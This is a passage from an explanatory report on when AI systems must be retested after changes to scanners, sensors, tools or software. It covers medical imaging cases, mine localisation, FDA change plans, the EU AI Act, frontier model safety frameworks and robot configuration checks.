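|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 57 of 126 | 45.2% |
| Less added noise | 53 of 126 | 42.1% |
| More added noise | 52 of 126 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 of 126 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 of 126 | 26.2% |

The loss with 5 mm slices is probably real for this model. Soliman gives totals for each condition, not the number of nodules found in only one of the two, but the totals limit the possible values of McNemar's z. Even if the model had found entirely different nodules in the two conditions, 57 in one and 33 in the other, z would be 2.5. The effect of noise is less certain. For the drop from 57 to 52, z could be from 0.5 to 2.2, depending on how many nodules the model gained as well as lost. Both calculations treat the nodules as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 126 nodules came from only 21 patients.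 In one scan, the model missed all 10 nodules under every condition.

The simulation is also cruder than a real scanner. Soliman acknowledges that adding noise to a finished image doesn't capture how each scanner reconstructs its images or the texture of its noise. The "3 mm" slices were actually spaced 2.5 mm apart. A model that finds fewer than half of the nodules to begin with may not react as a commercial product would.

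Simulation is still an easy way to look for weaknesses. If a model fails on simulated 5 mm slices, a hospital has good reason to test real ones before it changes its protocol. The hospital learns less from a pass, because the real scanner may differ in ways nobody simulated.

### Holding out devices, people and time

Developers can prepare for new equipment by training without some of their existing equipment and then testing on it. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, did this in stages for a system that locates people in a mine. The system recognises each section of tunnel from a smartphone's readings of the Earth's magnetic field, which ore and other features of the mine distort slightly.

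In one study, researchers trained and tested 112 versions of a model in three ways. Median precision was 0.992 with a random split of the recordings, 0.797 on a phone absent from training, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new. Precision was higher on the random split partly because the recordings consisted of overlapping stretches, so the training set could contain near copies of the test data. The random split was also a poor guide to design, because adding data on the phone's tilt usually improved results on that split but, for the best-performing types of input, worsened them on new phones and people.

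The final stage tests whether the models still work after time has passed. Platte and colleagues returned to one of the mines 34 months later with a phone that hadn't existed when they trained the models, and tested the models unchanged. One design, which they had trained 299 times, had a median precision of 0.953 on an unseen phone in the original recordings. On the return visit, its median precision was 0.407 in the sections they could still reach. Some of the drop comes from the test itself, because the original markers had been removed and the team had to work out their positions.

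One rule for going ahead is based on the weakest training runs rather than the average. It requires the precision that 95% of runs exceed to be at least five or ten times what guessing would achieve. The average can hide failed runs. In one design, 34 of 77 runs collapsed and learned nothing useful, yet the average was still far above chance. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a developer needs at least 59 runs to be 95% sure of a lower limit on the precision that 95% of runs exceed, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

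That protects a developer retraining a model for a new sensor against an unlucky run. It does little for a hospital with one finished model, where the uncertainty comes from the patients and equipment. In the mine, too, the choice of locations affected the result several times as much as the choice of training run.

The comparison with guessing also sets a low bar. After 34 months, 95% of the runs had a precision above 0.39, and the stricter threshold was only 0.24, so the design passed even though its precision had fallen by more than half. It would have failed a non-inferiority test against the original results with any sensible margin. Beating chance may be enough for a new system when the alternative is no system, but a miner who already relies on the old phone needs a comparison with that phone.

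## Who must retest, and what triggers it

A team can retest a system only if it knows that the input path has changed. In Aberdeen, the mammography machines got new software, and the recall rate jumped before anyone had connected the two. Rules on retesting have to specify which changes require a retest, who has to notice them, and what evidence is then needed.

The most detailed rules come from medicine. The FDA lets manufacturers agree on changes with it in advance, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The Royal College of Radiologists advises British hospitals on monitoring the AI they already use. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A voluntary EU code of practice covers developers of the largest general-purpose models.

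| Rules | Changes that count | Who has to notice | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Listed changes to the AI product that would otherwise need a new application | The manufacturer | The tests and pass marks in the plan |
| Royal College advice | Updates to the AI, the scanners or the image-processing software | The hospital | Local audits, and revalidation by the supplier |
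| EU AI Act | Unplanned changes to the AI system that affect its compliance, and changes of purpose | Mainly the provider | A new conformity assessment |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Changes that undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable | The developer | An updated risk assessment and report |

Only the Royal College asks somebody to look out for updates to another company's scanner, and its advice is not law.

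### Agreeing changes with the FDA in advance

FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a 2024 version with the same title. The plan's structure stayed the same, judging by the summary of the newer version in Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA Group, which publishes an industry newsletter, reports that the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy.

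A plan has three parts. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays wants it to work with more X-ray machines. The first part, the description of modifications, would list that change and give the performance the software must reach on the new machines. The second, the modification protocol, would set out how the maker will collect images, retrain the model if necessary, test it against pass marks fixed beforehand, and release the update. The third, the impact assessment, would cover the benefits and risks of the change, both alone and combined with every other change in the plan.

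Manufacturers don't have to have a plan, according to FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), but those without one apply to the agency again for each significant change. A company that has a plan checks before releasing an update that the plan lists the change and that it has carried out the change exactly as the protocol prescribes. If both conditions are met, the company records the change and releases it without a new application.

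A change outside the plan falls under the FDA's ordinary rules, which require a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The thermal camera discussed below is one example. A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the company departs from the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to use a different method of establishing the right answers than the protocol specifies, so it needs a new application.

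The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is. If a company departs from its plan without the authorisation it needs, the FDA can treat the product as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek an injunction.

Under the 2024 text, if an update fails its tests, the manufacturer is to record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted test files (a hypothetical example). This restriction matters because repeated testing makes it easier to pass by luck. Suppose an update's loss of sensitivity exactly equals the non-inferiority margin. If each test has a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the update has a 2.5% chance of passing one test and a 7.3% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

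The FDA also recommends comparing each update with both the original product and the latest version. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, had to meet a similar standard when its maker updated it under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to reach the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and be no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Neither test is enough alone. For example, if the target for sensitivity were 75% and the original product had achieved 90%, an update that achieved 80% would meet the target despite being ten percentage points worse than the original.

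### New cameras and scanners under a plan

Under the 2024 guidance, a plan can cover a new source of the same kind of signal, such as a different make, model or version of an imaging system. For new kinds of input, the guidance allows only "limited modifications", such as adding a patient's age.

The FDA illustrates the difference with software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The software was validated with one camera, but the maker's plan allows other smartphones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs well enough on their images. The maker tests two more smartphones, finds performance "statistically equivalent" to the original, and updates the labelling without a new application. It then wants to use a thermal camera, which the plan doesn't mention, so it has to apply again.

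This is a sensible place to draw the line, but a change that doesn't cross it can still affect results. Both slide scanners in the ArteraAI study take ordinary colour images, yet 3 of 50 samples changed risk group between them. A minimum camera specification helps only with the properties it lists. Two phones with the same resolution may sharpen and colour their photographs differently, which is roughly what went wrong in Aberdeen.

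Revalidation therefore depends mostly on the test, but the example doesn't define "statistically equivalent". A manufacturer could take it to mean "no significant difference", which a very small test would easily satisfy. The FDA does use a non-inferiority margin in its example of software that monitors patients in intensive care.

The agency also recommends that public summaries include the performance a changed product must achieve, although companies may leave out trade secrets. The summary of ArteraAI's scanner plan gives no such figures.

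The FDA has made labelling rules binding for some products. *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), a Federal Register order, covers software that takes measurements from medical images and comes with a change plan. The first product it covers, from Caption Health, estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Manufacturers must describe the compatible imaging hardware and protocols in detail and keep a version history of changes made under the plan. They must also test enough cases from each important group, including groups defined by how the images were acquired, to give a confidence interval for each.

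A hospital can use that label to check whether a new scanner is compatible before buying it. The label might not have helped in Aberdeen, where only the scanner's software changed. The order doesn't expressly require a list of compatible scanner software versions, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

### Few products have a plan

Of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. This is the best count of these plans, and it comes from *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026). Eglovitch (2026) reports the results in a news article, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

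| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The missing elements probably reflect what companies and the FDA published more than what the plans contain, because the FDA expects every plan to have a list, a protocol and an impact assessment. The notification details are more worrying for hospitals. Where there was a notification plan, 70% notified users through changes to the labelling or instructions and only 30% through direct correspondence, so a hospital that doesn't reread the instructions could miss a change.

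The 5.4% may be slightly low. Eglovitch reports that the first plan in the count dates from the third quarter of 2023, but the FDA authorised Caption Health's product, with its plan, that February. A separate study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The samples differ, so the true share remains uncertain, but the great majority of devices in both studies had no plan.

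Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect that unidentified barriers discourage manufacturers. Some companies may not expect to make significant changes. A plan is also of little use to a company that can't predict which scanners its customers will buy.

### When another company updates the scanner

The problem in Aberdeen could still arise even if every AI product had a plan, because a plan governs changes that the AI's maker chooses to make. The plan could list a new version of a mammography machine's software, but the AI's maker can't test that version without knowing it exists.

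Three organisations each hold part of the information. The scanner's maker knows what its update changes but may not know which AI systems hospitals run on the images. The AI's maker knows which images it tested its system on but may not hear about the update. The hospital deals with both companies but may have no reason to think that an update meant for human readers could affect the AI.

Incident reports won't reliably fill this gap. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after its release, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because that isn't a reportable event. A system that flags too few people can also escape notice, as happened with the Philips machines in Switzerland.

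The Royal College of Radiologists gives hospitals most of the responsibility for noticing changes in an AI system's performance. It asks each department to name a person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. Departments should compare the AI's results across scanners and image-processing software, and watch especially closely after either changes. If performance shifts, they should contact the supplier, which may need to recalibrate or retrain the system. Whatever the supplier does, departments should tell the UK medicines and devices regulator about any incident that harmed or nearly harmed a patient.

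Manufacturers remain legally responsible for surveillance of their products on the market. The College gives hospitals a list of questions to check that suppliers do this. They include whether the supplier revalidates performance "when new scanners or image-processing updates are introduced", how it detects declining performance, and whether it helps hospitals with local testing after an update. Where a hospital runs several AI products through a shared platform, the College also wants the hospital to establish which company produces the monitoring data.

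These are good questions for the companies that supply the AI and the platform, but the College offers no matching list for the scanner's maker, which knows when its next update is due. A hospital could ask the maker for a month's notice and a description of any change to the images, then pass both on to the AI's supplier.

Hospital records may have the same gap. Under British regulations in force since October 2024, providers must keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. For each product, the inventory must give the company, brand name and current version, as well as the years in which the provider first installed the software and installed the current version. An inventory in Aberdeen would have listed Mia, but not necessarily the mammography machines' software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Even if it had covered the machines,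 the year alone would not have been enough to match the jumps in recall rate to upgrades made on different dates. Hospitals could easily add the scanners' software versions and exact installation dates.

The College also suggests tracking how often the AI and the radiologists disagree. In its example, the disagreement rate for collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts a review of the affected cases. The College lets each hospital decide how many cases to audit. With 100 cases per audit, a rise from 3 to 8 disagreements could easily be chance (z is about 1.6), but the same percentage rise with 200 cases per audit, from 6 to 16 disagreements, would be harder to attribute to chance (z is about 2.2).

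### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the provider defined in advance and documented are exempt, much as they are under an FDA plan.

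The definition covers an unplanned new sensor that the provider adds to its own product, if the sensor affects accuracy. It fits the Aberdeen upgrade less well, because the Act refers to a change to the AI system and the mammography machine was a separate product from another company. On a narrow reading, the AI system had not changed, so the upgrade could not be a substantial modification, no matter how many more women the system recalled.

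Other articles partly cover this case. Organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor them according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider about risks. If they control the input data, they must also ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Providers must collect and analyse data on performance after sale. A hospital would have good reason to report the jump in recalls, but these duties work best once somebody has noticed a problem.

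*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe its planned changes, so it is unclear whether "other mammography machines" would be enough or the provider would have to name each model. It adds that the Act's term for these changes has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate law on medical devices, which many of the same products must satisfy. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that a proposed revision would add change plans to that law, but warns that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee.

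As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check which date is in force before they plan an update. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025.

### General-purpose models with new tools

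The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, helps those developers show they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it write a report for the EU's AI Office on why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report when they have reason to believe this justification no longer holds.

The code's examples include giving a model access to more tools and materially changing how it is built into other systems, which are similar to the interface changes described earlier. A new modality would often qualify too, because it usually changes what a model can do. A change can qualify even if the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stay the same. A developer that makes such a change deliberately has to finish the new assessment before release.

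The companies' own safety frameworks vary more. They concern severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and the companies revise them often.

| Framework | What prompts a new assessment | Would a new interface with the same weights count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | New frontier models, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing one | Yes, if existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply |
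| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Perhaps, if Google treats it as a new version with new capabilities |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Mainly a schedule, with risk reports every three to six months | Not by itself, but the next report could cover it |

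OpenAI's wording covers a new interface most directly, since it includes significant new features. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a full assessment after a large gain in capability, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's abilities. A schedule doesn't depend on anyone recognising that a change is important, but a risky new tool could be in use for months before the next report.

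In all three cases, the company judges whether a change is large enough to require retesting. A browser tool that makes a model slightly more useful for research may not affect its ability to help with weapons, so the company can reasonably leave the tool out of its weapons assessment. But the same tool could let the model submit forms on real websites, and that risk needs testing even if the framework doesn't require it.

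These documents also have the same weakness as the medical rules. OpenAI knows when it releases a browser tool, but it may not know that a clinic has connected its model to a program that sends letters. It also would not hear if the program's maker changed the default from "draft" to "send", so the clinic has to notice such changes itself.

### Robots that check their own configuration

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey by researchers at Xspark AI and four universities, proposes change control for robots. It ties every safety claim to a particular combination of robot, software, task, tools and surroundings. The evidence for a claim should also state which changes would require new tests, so that people don't have to work this out after each update.

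The proposal's list of relevant changes includes replacing or recalibrating a sensor, updating firmware, changing a tool or the weight a robot carries, and altering a network or cloud service. Each safety-relevant change needs an impact analysis. A minor change may then need only targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body, its core behaviour or the hazards it faces may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

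The paper's most useful idea for the scanner problem is "runtime admission". Before a robot performs a task, software checks the robot's configuration and health, and whether the evidence for that task is still valid. It can then allow the task, restrict it, refuse it or ask a person. If a technician fits an unfamiliar camera, the software might limit the robot to slow movement until someone has tested the camera.

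Mammography software could do something similar with the version number in each image's header. When an unfamiliar version appeared, it would withhold its score and alert the hospital and its own maker. This would have caught the Aberdeen upgrade on the first image, without one company having to notify another. The check depends on accurate headers, and it would miss any change that didn't alter the version number.

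*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* is a framework, not an experiment or a binding standard. It leaves the limit of what counts as a minor change to each industry's standards. Replacing a camera with another of the same model might need only a calibration check, but a camera with a wider lens could change how the robot estimates distance.

### Retesting everything or only what the change affects

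The case for retesting everything is that people are poor at predicting what a change will affect. Human readers could hardly see the change in sharpness in Aberdeen, so an impact analysis might well have classed it as minor. Training a language model on images weakened its refusals of typed requests, and a developer might have thought it safe not to retest those refusals. A company also has a financial interest in deciding that its own change is small, and a rule that requires every test after every change removes that decision.

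Some of the evidence needed for retesting takes years to collect, such as a system's sensitivity in a small ethnic group, and a hospital may have to switch off a useful system in the meantime. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment in the EU often lead manufacturers to sell a model that stays fixed after release. A fixed model can't adapt when hospitals replace their equipment, so strict rules on changing the model can leave it less suited to new inputs.

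Proportionate retesting avoids much of this cost. When Tesla removed radar, for example, the cars' crash ratings stayed in force. This approach requires people to understand which evidence depends on which part, and to keep records of those dependencies. If they overlook one, the approach fails without warning.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let D be the extra cost of a full retest, p the chance that targeted tests miss a harmful effect which the full retest would catch, and H the harm that would follow. The full retest is worth its cost when

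p × H > D

Suppose a full retest costs £45,000 more than a targeted one and p is 1%. The full retest is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed £4.5 million. If p is 5%, that threshold falls to £900,000. On these figures, a full retest would often be justified for a system that drives cars but rarely for a tool that sorts a hospital's post.

Nobody knows p, because it is how often the people doing the impact analysis are wrong. A regulator could estimate it by choosing some supposedly minor changes at random and requiring a full retest of each. By the rule of three, if none of 60 such retests contradicted the impact analysis, that would suggest p is below about 5%, at least for changes of the same kind. One manufacturer may take many years to make 60 changes, but a regulator could pool results across companies.

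The random retests would also discourage companies from calling a large change minor. Some checks are so easy that there is little reason to make them depend on anyone's judgement. A clinic can look at its recall rate after every scanner update, and a developer can count tokens or confirm that a tool still saves a draft, even when no one expects a difference.
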